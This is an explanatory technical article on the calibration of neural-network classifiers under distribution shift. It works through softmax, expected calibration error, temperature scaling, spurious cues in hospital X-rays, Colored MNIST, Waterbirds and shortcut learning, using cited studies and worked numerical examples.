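# Calibration and overconfidence under distribution shift

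## Confidence, calibration and changes of domain

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and they give a probability along with the class. A classifier is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right. This matters whenever someone acts on the probability. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that might pass scans to a physician when the software has low confidence. If the software is confident and wrong, nobody reviews the scan. A classifier that is well calibrated on data like its training data can still make such confident errors on data from somewhere else.

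### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a network produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network that tells cats, dogs and toads apart gives a photograph the logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it predicts, is 84%.

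Softmax guarantees that the three numbers are positive and add up to one. It does not guarantee that 84% of such photographs show cats. That further property is calibration, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 80%, 80 should be right. If only 65 are right, the model is overconfident at that level; if 90 are right, it is underconfident. The definition applies to groups of predictions, since a single prediction is simply right or wrong. It also ignores the probabilities of the classes that the model did not choose. Stricter definitions exist that take those in, but Minderer and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, work with the top class alone.

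### Measuring the gap

Hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so in practice one sorts them into bins of similar confidence and compares averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

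Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. As an example, an invented two-class model makes 100 predictions. With two classes, the confidence cannot fall below 50%, so three equal bins cover the range from 50% to 100%.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
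| 50–67% | 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 67–83% | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 83–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125, or 12.5%. Overall the model is right 75% of the time at a mean confidence of 83.5%, a difference of only 8.5 points. The ECE is larger because the lowest bin errs in the other direction: the model is underconfident there, and the absolute value keeps that error from cancelling the overconfidence elsewhere. It follows that an ECE alone does not tell you whether a model is over- or underconfident. (It also changes with the choice of bins, one of several weaknesses that have led researchers to report other scores beside it.)

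A reliability diagram shows the direction of miscalibration by plotting accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis, with a point or bar for each bin. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, while overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins lie above it. In the example, the point at 0.60 is above the diagonal and the points at 0.80 and 0.95 are below it. As Guo and colleagues warn, the usual diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may reflect only a few predictions.

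### Calibrated and useless, accurate and miscalibrated

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its predictions don't distinguish between inputs. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten pictures, of which seven show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. A model that ignores the pictures and answers "cat, 70%" every time is right seven times out of ten, so its ECE is zero. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out, more refined forecasts would let people fit their decisions to the day. The constant forecast lacks sharpness, which is how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts account for. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that squared error falls as sharpness rises and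 grows with miscalibration, so a good forecaster needs both calibration and sharpness.

A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. One that is right 95% of the time but always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of 35%. Anyone testing whether a method improves calibration therefore has to look at accuracy separately. If confidence stays at 90% while accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, even though the model is no better at signalling uncertainty.

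### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier photograph become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 63%, 23% and 14%, so confidence drops from 84% to 63%. With $T = 0.5$, confidence would rise to 98%. The largest logit stays the largest at any temperature, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

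Fitting $T$ requires a set of labelled examples. The chosen value minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the examples. This loss is high for confident mistakes. It is 0.7 for an example whose correct class received 50%, and 4.6 for one whose correct class received 1%.

Engineers must fit the temperature to examples that the network did not train on. A large network often classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, so 99% confidence looks justified on those examples, and a temperature fitted to them would not correct the overconfidence on new data. Engineers normally set aside part of the original data for fitting, so the held-out examples come from the training distribution. That is usually the only labelled data they have at that stage, and it is the right choice if the model will be used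 on data of the same kind, which Guo and colleagues explicitly assume.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, which corrects the average overconfidence in one domain but carries no information about how far accuracy will fall in another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted the temperature on clean satellite images and then tested models on images degraded by cloud. For one model at medium cloud severity, the ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

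### The finding of 2017, and what became of it

Guo and colleagues showed that the networks of their day were overconfident even without any change in the data. They compared LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes. LeNet got 44.92% of the test pictures wrong and had an ECE of 4.85%. The ResNet got 27.83% wrong, but its ECE was 16.53%. Temperature scaling, which cannot change the error rate, cut the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%.

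Guo and colleagues' explanation is that a network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and a network with more capacity can lower it further this way. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on the test set got worse. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (fewer restraints on the size of the weights) were all associated with higher ECE, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

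The finding holds less well for newer models. Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that several newer families of image model were both more accurate and better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent models were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of web photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. When the researchers degraded the pictures with noise, blur or fog, accuracy fell, but so did the ECE of these recent models, because confidence rose relative to accuracy and offset part of the initial underconfidence. In older models, which were already overconfident, the same change made the overconfidence extreme.

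So a model's calibration before a shift depends on its generation, but the shift moved it in the same direction in both generations. The improvement also seems to depend on how the models were trained. After Hekler and colleagues retrained the recent models on a set of skin-lesion images, ECE and error again rose together as the images got worse. They suspect that the earlier robustness came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, but they did not test the causes separately.

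### Domains, shifts and spurious cues

A domain is a setting that data come from, such as a hospital, a machine or a style of picture. A model is trained on data from a source domain and then tested on data from a target domain. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and test data.

Hospital X-rays make a good example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The technicians who take X-rays place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, and the tokens often differ from site to site. A network trained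 to name the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and heat maps of its decisions picked out the token. (It could manage without. Most regions of an NIH image were enough, each on its own, to identify the hospital.)

In training data pooled from Mount Sinai and NIH, a Mount Sinai token goes with a one-in-three chance of pneumonia, so a network can lower its average loss by using the token, even though it has nothing to do with the lungs. The token is a spurious cue, meaning a feature whose relation to the label differs between domains. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the feature adds information during training and none afterwards. The wider definition also covers cues that weaken or reverse. Other examples include image textures, backgrounds and rare words in text. *Rank-Constrained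 Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy can stay high while a model fails badly on particular groups.

Heat maps from a different network cannot show whether the pneumonia detector used the hospital's identity, so Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen one without; 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. I take this as strong evidence that the detector relied on the hospital's identity, even though Indiana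 had only 39 pneumonia cases, which makes its figures rough.

Calibration also got worse, and a change of domain can make a model either overconfident or underconfident. Zech and colleagues report calibration slopes, for which 1 is ideal. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* explains that a slope below 1 indicates overconfident probabilities. A model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH had a slope of 0.047. Training at NIH and testing at Mount Sinai gave a slope of 10.4, which means the probabilities were very underconfident.

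Part of the trouble at these hospitals had nothing to do with tokens, and it helps to separate the kinds of shift. Write $p(x)$ for the distribution of inputs and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of a label given an input. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes three cases:

- Covariate shift: $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. A second hospital takes more blurred X-rays, but any given image means what it meant before.
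- Prior probability shift: the frequency of the labels, $p(y)$, changes, while the inputs within each class look the same. Pneumonia is rarer, but a pneumonia X-ray looks no different.
- Concept shift: $p(y \mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ does not. Mount Sinai's labels came close to this, because its labelling software was readier to count a merely possible pneumonia as a case.

Covariate shift would not harm the calibration of a model that gave the correct probability for every image, because mixing the same images in new proportions leaves each probability correct. Real models are calibrated only on average, so new proportions can make them overconfident. Suppose that half the images given 80% confidence are sharp, with 95% of predictions right, and half are blurred, with 65% right. Average accuracy is then 80%. In a hospital where nine in ten of these images are blurred, accuracy falls to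 68%. A spurious cue, such as a token in the image, causes a worse problem because the correct probability for an image with that cue changes between hospitals, and fitting the source data more carefully will not reveal the change.

Three questions follow. The first is why training on such cues so often produces overconfidence, when the X-ray slopes show that underconfidence is also possible. The second is how to measure calibration, and on which data, when the target domain may have no labels. The third is whether consistency regularisation would help. This method adds a penalty to the training loss when predictions that ought to agree differ, such as those of models for two similar hospitals. The penalty might discourage reliance on a cue that only one of the hospitals has, but experiments are needed to show whether it improves calibration in a new domain or only accuracy.

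## Coloured digits: a calibrated model whose cue reverses

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset in which a spurious cue makes a calibrated model overconfident, and it is simple enough to work through the whole process by hand. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by colouring MNIST's grey pictures of handwritten digits so that the relation between colour and label differs between domains. Researchers still use it, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes it as a standard task in DomainBed, a benchmark for domain generalisation. Domain generalisation means training on several source domains to do well on an unseen target domain.

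### How the data are made

The task is to tell low digits from high ones. Arjovsky and colleagues first labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped the label of a random quarter of the images, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label only 75% of the time. Last, they coloured images red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colours for some of them. They did this for 10% of the images in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain, where red therefore usually means 0.

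Colour is therefore the better guide in both training domains and a very bad one in the test domain. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled training data and does not penalise relying on colour. The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way classified 87.4% of the training images correctly, but only 17.1% of the test images. Networks given the same digits in grey scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% that shape alone allows. The dataset was designed to produce this failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often real cues reverse, but it does show exactly where the overconfidence comes from.

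In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) replaced the picture with two bits, one for shape (low or high digit) and one for colour (red or green). These "two-bit" environments have only four possible inputs, and the best prediction for each can be found by counting how often each label occurs with it.

### The best predictor on the pooled data

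Suppose the two training domains are equally large. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one and 80% of the other, so it agrees in 85% of the pool. Shape agrees in 75%, and whether shape is right for a given image has no bearing on whether colour is. In a pool of 10,000 images, the counts are:

| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Shape wrong | 2,125 | 375 |

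A model sees only whether the cues point to the same label. They do so in 6,750 images, those where both are right and those where both are wrong, and the label they point to is correct in 6,375 of them:

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.85}{0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15} = 0.944$$

In the other 3,250 images the cues point to different labels, and colour is right in 2,125:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.85}{0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75 \times 0.15} = 0.654$$

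The best predictor therefore follows both cues with 94.4% confidence when they agree, and sides with colour with 65.4% confidence when they disagree. Kamath and colleagues obtained the same predictor by minimising squared error. On their scale from −1 to 1, the two predictions are 0.8889 and 0.3077. Minimising the negative log-likelihood also produces this predictor, because both losses are lowest when the model gives each input its true probability.

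The predictor is perfectly calibrated on the pool by construction. Predictions made with 94.4% confidence are right 94.4% of the time, and those made with 65.4% confidence are right 65.4% of the time. It always picks the label indicated by colour, so its accuracy and mean confidence are both 85%. A predictor that used only shape would also be calibrated, with accuracy and confidence both at 75%, but its average negative log-likelihood would be 0.56 instead of 0.35. Training on the pool will therefore always favour the predictor that uses colour.

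### What happens when colour changes

The table follows this one predictor into other domains. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all of them.

| Colour agrees with the label | Images where the cues agree | Accuracy at 94.4% confidence | Accuracy at 65.4% confidence | Overall accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (training pool) | 67.5% | 94.4% | 65.4% | 85% | 85.0% | 0 |
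| 90% (training domain) | 70% | 96.4% | 75.0% | 90% | 85.7% | 4.3 |
| 80% (training domain) | 65% | 92.3% | 57.1% | 80% | 84.3% | 4.3 |
| 50% (colour useless) | 50% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 50% | 79.9% | 29.9 |
| 10% (colour reversed) | 30% | 25.0% | 3.6% | 10% | 74.1% | 64.1 |

In the reversed domain, the model has 10% accuracy at a mean confidence of 74%. Its least accurate predictions are those made at 65.4% confidence, where shape and colour disagree and the model predicts from colour. Nearly all of these are wrong. A shape-only predictor would have 75% confidence and 75% accuracy in every row, with an ECE of zero.

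Mean confidence falls from 85% to 74% as colour becomes less reliable, because the cues disagree more often and the model's confidence is lower when they do. If colour agrees with the label in a share $q$ of the images, accuracy is $q$ and mean confidence is about $0.727 + 0.145q$. Confidence therefore falls far too slowly, by about 1.5 points for every 10 points of accuracy lost. When the cues disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the model's prediction follows the training odds, which favour colour.

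The pooled predictor does worse in the reversed domain than a predictor that always answers 50%. Kamath and colleagues report a squared-error loss of 0.985 for the pooled predictor, compared with 0.5 for the constant predictor and 0.375 for one that uses only shape.

Trained networks come close to these accuracy figures. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST with three methods. The network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains scored 85.4% on those images and 11.0% after the reversal, close to the 85% and 10% given by the two-bit calculation. The ERM networks of 2019 were somewhat further off. Their 87.4% is above the 85% that the two cues allow, presumably because they had memorised some of the flipped labels. The 64-point calibration error, however, is for the ideal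 predictor, and a real network trained for a long time on limited data could have a larger one.

### Overconfidence without overfitting

The two-bit predictor has four possible inputs and unlimited data, and it gives each input exactly the probability that holds in the pool. It therefore does not have the kind of overfitting that Guo and colleagues blamed for overconfidence. More data, a smaller network or stronger regularisation would not change the 64 points.

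A change in how common the classes are can do the same. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier, calibrated on the source domain, needs correcting when label frequencies change. In the previous section's hospital X-rays, a third of the images from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from Indiana. If pneumonia looked the same in both places, an X-ray with a 50% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have a chance of about 2% in Indiana. Bayes' rule would then give the corrected probability once someone had estimated the new frequencies. In the coloured digits, both labels are equally common in every domain, so there is no such correction to make.

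### The warning in the training domains

The pooled predictor is already miscalibrated by 4.3 points in each training domain. It is underconfident where colour agrees 90% of the time and overconfident where colour agrees 80% of the time. These errors are clearest among predictions made with 65.4% confidence, of which 75% are right in the first domain and 57% in the second. The errors cancel when the domains are pooled, so an ECE computed only on pooled validation data would be zero.

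Wald and colleagues likewise point out that recalibrating a model on pooled data can leave it miscalibrated in individual domains. They also show that requiring calibration in every training domain is a strong constraint. In the two-bit problem, only the shape-only predictor and the one that always answers 50% meet it, so penalising calibration error in each domain can push a model away from using colour.

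The warning depends on the training domains differing. If colour had agreed 85% of the time in both, training would have produced the same predictor with no calibration error in either domain, and it would still have been 64 points off after the reversal. The size of the warning is also a poor guide to the size of the later failure. The same 4.3 points precede a gap of 30 points if colour becomes useless and 64 if it reverses.

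### Accuracy can hold while calibration fails

Kamath and colleagues also studied a version in which shape is the stronger cue. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. The best pooled predictor now follows shape whenever the cues disagree. Its confidence is 96.9% when they agree and 72.3% when they do not.

This predictor always picks the label that the shape indicates, so its accuracy is 90% in every domain and reversing the colours changes none of its answers. But its calibration fails when colour agrees only 10% of the time: predictions made with 96.9% confidence are right half the time, while those made with 72.3% confidence are right 98.8% of the time. The ECE rises from zero on the pool to 30 points.

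Overall the model has become underconfident, with a mean confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 90%. Colour now contradicts shape in most images, which lowers the model's confidence in correct answers. The direction of the calibration error therefore depends on whether the spurious cue decides the prediction or only adjusts the confidence in it. This may be one reason why some models become underconfident when the domain changes. Someone who tested only this model's accuracy would conclude that it was robust.

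### What temperature can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling fitted on the training pool does not change the first predictor, because its probabilities are already correct there and the fitted temperature is therefore 1.

Fitting the temperature on labelled examples from the reversed domain would not fix the calibration either. With two classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 50%, and accuracy stays at 10% at any temperature, so at least 40 points of the 64-point gap between confidence and accuracy remain. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the probabilities become uniform as the temperature rises without limit. Here, that means 50% for each class, so reducing the gap to 40 points requires giving every image the same confidence. A temperature fitted to the reversed domain would rise without limit, because any preference for the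 predicted class increases the loss.

If colour is uninformative rather than reversed, temperature scaling helps in part. The temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood in that domain is about 3.7. It lowers the two confidence levels to 68% and 54%, and the ECE from 30 points to 18. The remaining error comes mostly from images where the cues disagree, on which the model is right 25% of the time, because temperature scaling cannot lower confidence below 50%. Raising the temperature further would bring the mean confidence down to 50%, equal to the accuracy. If all predictions then fell into one bin, the ECE would be close to zero, even though the model is right 75% of the time on the half of the images where the cues agree and 25% on the half where they disagree.

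Temperature scaling cannot correct the wrong answers in the reversed domain because it never changes the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property, so any other linear correction can change some answers. Swapping every answer in the reversed domain would raise accuracy from 10% to 90%, but an engineer needs labels from that domain to know that the answers should be swapped. The same correction would make most answers wrong in the domain where colour still agrees with the label 90% of the time.

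### How covariate shift differs

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) classifies Colored MNIST as concept shift. A red image of a high digit has label 1 with probability 94.4% in the training pool and 25% in the reversed domain. The input distribution also changes, though, because colour and digit indicate the same label in 67.5% of the pool but only 30% of the reversed domain.

The effects of the two changes can be separated. If the cues agreed in only 30% of the images but each combination of shape and colour kept its old meaning, this would be covariate shift. Accuracy and mean confidence would both fall from 85% to 74.1%, and the ECE would stay at zero. The change in frequency therefore accounts for 11 of the 75 points of accuracy that the model loses in the reversed domain. The change in what the colours mean accounts for the other 64 and causes all of the calibration error.

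*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of Colored MNIST with the milder kind of shift, in which the selection of images varies between domains but the probability of each label given the image stays the same. A model that had learned those probabilities would stay calibrated in every domain.

Real models seldom learn the true label probabilities exactly. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) give the condition for such a model's calibration to stay the same under covariate shift. For any set of probabilities the model predicts, calibration is equally good or bad in the source and target domains if and only if the inputs that receive that prediction have the same average true label probabilities in both. The mixture of sharp and blurred X-rays in the previous section fails this test, because the average was lower in the hospital with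 more blurred images.

A model can pass even with the wrong probabilities. In an example by Dong and colleagues, the input is a single number $x$, and both the model's score and the true probability depend only on how far $x$ is from zero. Most inputs are below zero in the source domain and above zero in the target domain. At $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the model gives one class a probability of 75% when the true probability is 50%, so it is overconfident by 25 points at that score both before and after the shift.

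## Waterbirds: how training makes a background cue count for too much

In the coloured digits, colour carried information about the label that shape lacked, so even the best possible predictor for the training data used it. Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs in which the bird alone determines the label, so the best possible predictor would ignore the background. Networks trained on these photographs use the background anyway, and their calibration gets much worse when it no longer predicts the label. Their reliance on the background must therefore come from the training process.

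### The pictures

The Waterbirds task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The dataset's makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another (*ExMap*, 2024). The water backgrounds show an ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. The training counts below come from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), and the test counts come from *Out of Spuriousity* (2024).

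| Group | Training images | Share | Test images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 2,255 | 39% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 2,255 | 39% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 642 | 11% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 642 | 11% |

Bird and background match in 95% of the training images and in half of the test images. A predictor that used only the background would be calibrated on the training set, with 98.4% confidence on land backgrounds and 85.2% on water backgrounds. On the test set, it would be right half the time with a mean confidence of 91.8%. Real networks do better because they also use the bird.

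The bird determines the label, so only the mix of pictures changes between the two sets, which makes this a covariate shift. As with the sharp and blurred X-rays in the first section, a network can look well calibrated on the training mix while being far too confident about the mismatched pictures, which make up only 5% of that mix.

### Calibration on the training mix and on the test set

In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) trained a 50-layer ResNet on half of the Waterbirds training images and kept the other half for validation. They compared the network's ordinary softmax confidence with several alternatives. The table lists softmax confidence first, then four of the alternatives, with all figures in percentages.

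| Method | ECE, training mix | Accuracy, training mix | ECE, test set | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 3.4 | 96.8 | 15.1 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 3.1 | 97.0 | 14.9 | 85.0 |
| Further training on the validation half | 1.1 | 96.9 | 15.3 | 85.9 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.7 | 96.8 | 17.5 | 86.0 |
| Data-driven confidence minimisation | 1.8 | 96.8 | 13.9 | 86.5 |

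For ordinary confidence, the ECE rose by 11.7 points while accuracy fell by 12.5, which is roughly what happens when a network makes more mistakes but stays as confident as before. A low ECE on the training mix also did not reliably predict a low ECE on the test set. Self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces the labels with a running average of labels and predictions, had the lowest ECE in the table on the training mix and the highest on the test set.

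In their own method, data-driven confidence minimisation, Choi and colleagues first train the network normally and find the validation images it gets wrong. They then continue training with an extra penalty that pulls the predictions for those images towards 50% for each class, while the ordinary loss still applies to the others. This is meant to make the network less confident about new images that resemble its known mistakes, too. Waterbirds provides few examples to learn from, since only 120 of the 2,397 validation images show a mismatched bird. The method lowered the test ECE by 1.2 points, but it also raised accuracy by 2.2 points, so the smaller ECE need not mean that the confidence had become more informative.

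*Change is Hard* (2023) provides a second set of measurements, which raise the same question about accuracy. Ordinary training had a test ECE of 12.9% and an accuracy of 84.1%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, had an ECE of 7.0% and an accuracy of 89.5%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest group loss, had an ECE of 9.1% and an accuracy of 88.8%, and invariant risk minimisation had 9.5% and 88.4%. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, mean confidence was between 96% and 98% under all four methods, and most of the improvement in ECE would come from fewer mistakes.

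Neither set of measurements separates the four groups, and there seem to be no published calibration errors by group. We can roughly estimate the errors for matching and mismatched pictures, because landbirds make up 77% of the training images and 78% of the test images, so the two sets differ mainly in the share of matching backgrounds. If accuracy on matching pictures is the same in both sets, and likewise for mismatched ones, Choi and colleagues' accuracy figures for ordinary confidence imply about 98% on matching pictures and 70% on mismatched ones. If the calibration error is again all overconfidence, it is about 2 points on matching pictures and 28 on mismatched ones.

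*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the most direct evidence on confidence within groups. In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the rest to a person. Jones and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on Waterbirds and four other datasets, and found that the group with the lowest accuracy had a disproportionate number of confident mistakes. On Waterbirds, raising the threshold improved accuracy over the whole test set, but accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious cue for hair colour, worst-group accuracy fell as the threshold rose, so higher confidence meant a greater chance of error in that group.

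### Why confidence keeps growing

Networks like these minimise the negative log-likelihood, which is also called cross-entropy. With two classes, the loss on an example depends only on its margin $m$, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other:

$$\text{loss} = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

| Margin | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
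| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, all the margins are positive, and doubling all the logits lowers the loss on every image without changing any answers. This doubling is equivalent to temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.5. Without regularisation or early stopping, the logits can keep growing as long as training continues.

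The flipped labels in the coloured digits limit the model's confidence. With unlimited data, raising confidence above 94.4% would increase the loss on images with the opposite label by more than it reduced the loss on the rest. Waterbirds has no deliberately flipped labels, and a large network can fit all 4,795 training images.

Growing logits raise the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. This does little harm on the training mix, where few answers are wrong. When the mix changes, the model's reliance on the background determines how many more answers become wrong. We still need to explain why training gives the background so much weight when the bird alone would be enough to classify the image.

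### A shortcut beats a perfect feature

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, answer this for a linear model with one weight per input. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, and 300 inputs:

$$x = (10z,\; y,\; \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{298})$$

The first input is a shortcut, ten times as large as the second, in which $z$ equals $y$ for 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The second input is the label itself, a perfect and stable feature like the bird's body. The other 298 inputs are random noise. A weight of 1 on the second input and 0 on all the others would classify every example correctly in both sets.

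Training on 1,000 examples did not produce that solution. The model classified every training example correctly, with a final loss of around one billionth, but its test accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut held and about 30% of those where the shortcut failed.

Many sets of weights separate the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends toward some of them more than others. Late in training, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so each step mainly increases those margins. Earlier work, which Puli and colleagues build on, shows that the weights of a linear model trained this way end up pointing in the same direction as the max-margin solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example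 a margin of at least 1.

The shortcut can produce the same margin as the stable feature with a much smaller squared weight. Getting a margin of 1 from the stable feature takes a weight of 1, whose square is 1. The shortcut input is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, whose square is 0.01. But on examples where the shortcut fails, that weight alone would give a margin of −1.

Noise can make up the difference. Suppose there were just one such exception. It needs 2 more units of margin, and its 298 noise values act as a fingerprint that no other example shares. Weights proportional to those values can supply the 2 units at a cost of 4/298, or about 0.013, and they have little effect on other examples because the noise there is unrelated. The shortcut and the memorised exception together cost about 0.02, compared with 1 for the stable feature. (The exact figure is a little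 higher, since the model must offset small effects on the other examples.)

Memorising more exceptions takes larger weights. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut still contributes more to the prediction than the stable feature as long as the exceptions are fewer than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise inputs to tell them apart, and the shortcut input is large enough. A new exception has a different pattern of noise, so the memorised weights don't help and the model is wrong more than half the time. This failure doesn't show up in the training loss, which is close to zero even for the exceptions in the training data.

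The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the shortcut input. Puli and colleagues chose that size to match the observation that networks usually learn shortcuts first. They found similar behaviour in neural networks and in linear models with a penalty on large weights, so the effect is not limited to the simplest case.

They measure accuracy and loss rather than confidence, but a training loss of a billionth requires margins of about 20, and weights large enough to produce those margins will probably give most new examples a confidence close to 100%, including those the model gets wrong. Their proposed remedy is also relevant to confidence. They replace cross-entropy with losses that rise again once a margin passes a chosen value, which pushes all the examples towards the same margin. In the linear model, when there are more examples than inputs, only the stable feature can give every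 example exactly the same margin, because a shortcut adds to the margin of some examples and subtracts from that of others.

### Memorised exceptions in larger models

Puli and colleagues' model has fewer weights than training examples. Networks usually have far more weights than examples, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the effect of the extra weights in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). They passed the Waterbirds images through a fixed, pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained a linear classifier on those. They scaled up the loss on rare groups so that all four groups counted equally.

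Larger models made fewer mistakes on average but did worse on the worst group. A model with only 90 random features had the lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, and its worst-group training error was 17.7%. Among models large enough to fit the training set perfectly, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. The worst group for these larger models was waterbirds on land, which had 56 training images. Without the extra weight on rare groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

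Sagawa and colleagues attribute the pattern to what a model has to memorise. A small model cannot fit the heavily weighted exceptions one by one, so it can lower its loss only by using the bird. A large model can use the background for most images and memorise the rest. In simulations, increasing model size hurt worst-group performance only when the majority groups were large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the stable one. With balanced groups, larger models also did better on the worst group.

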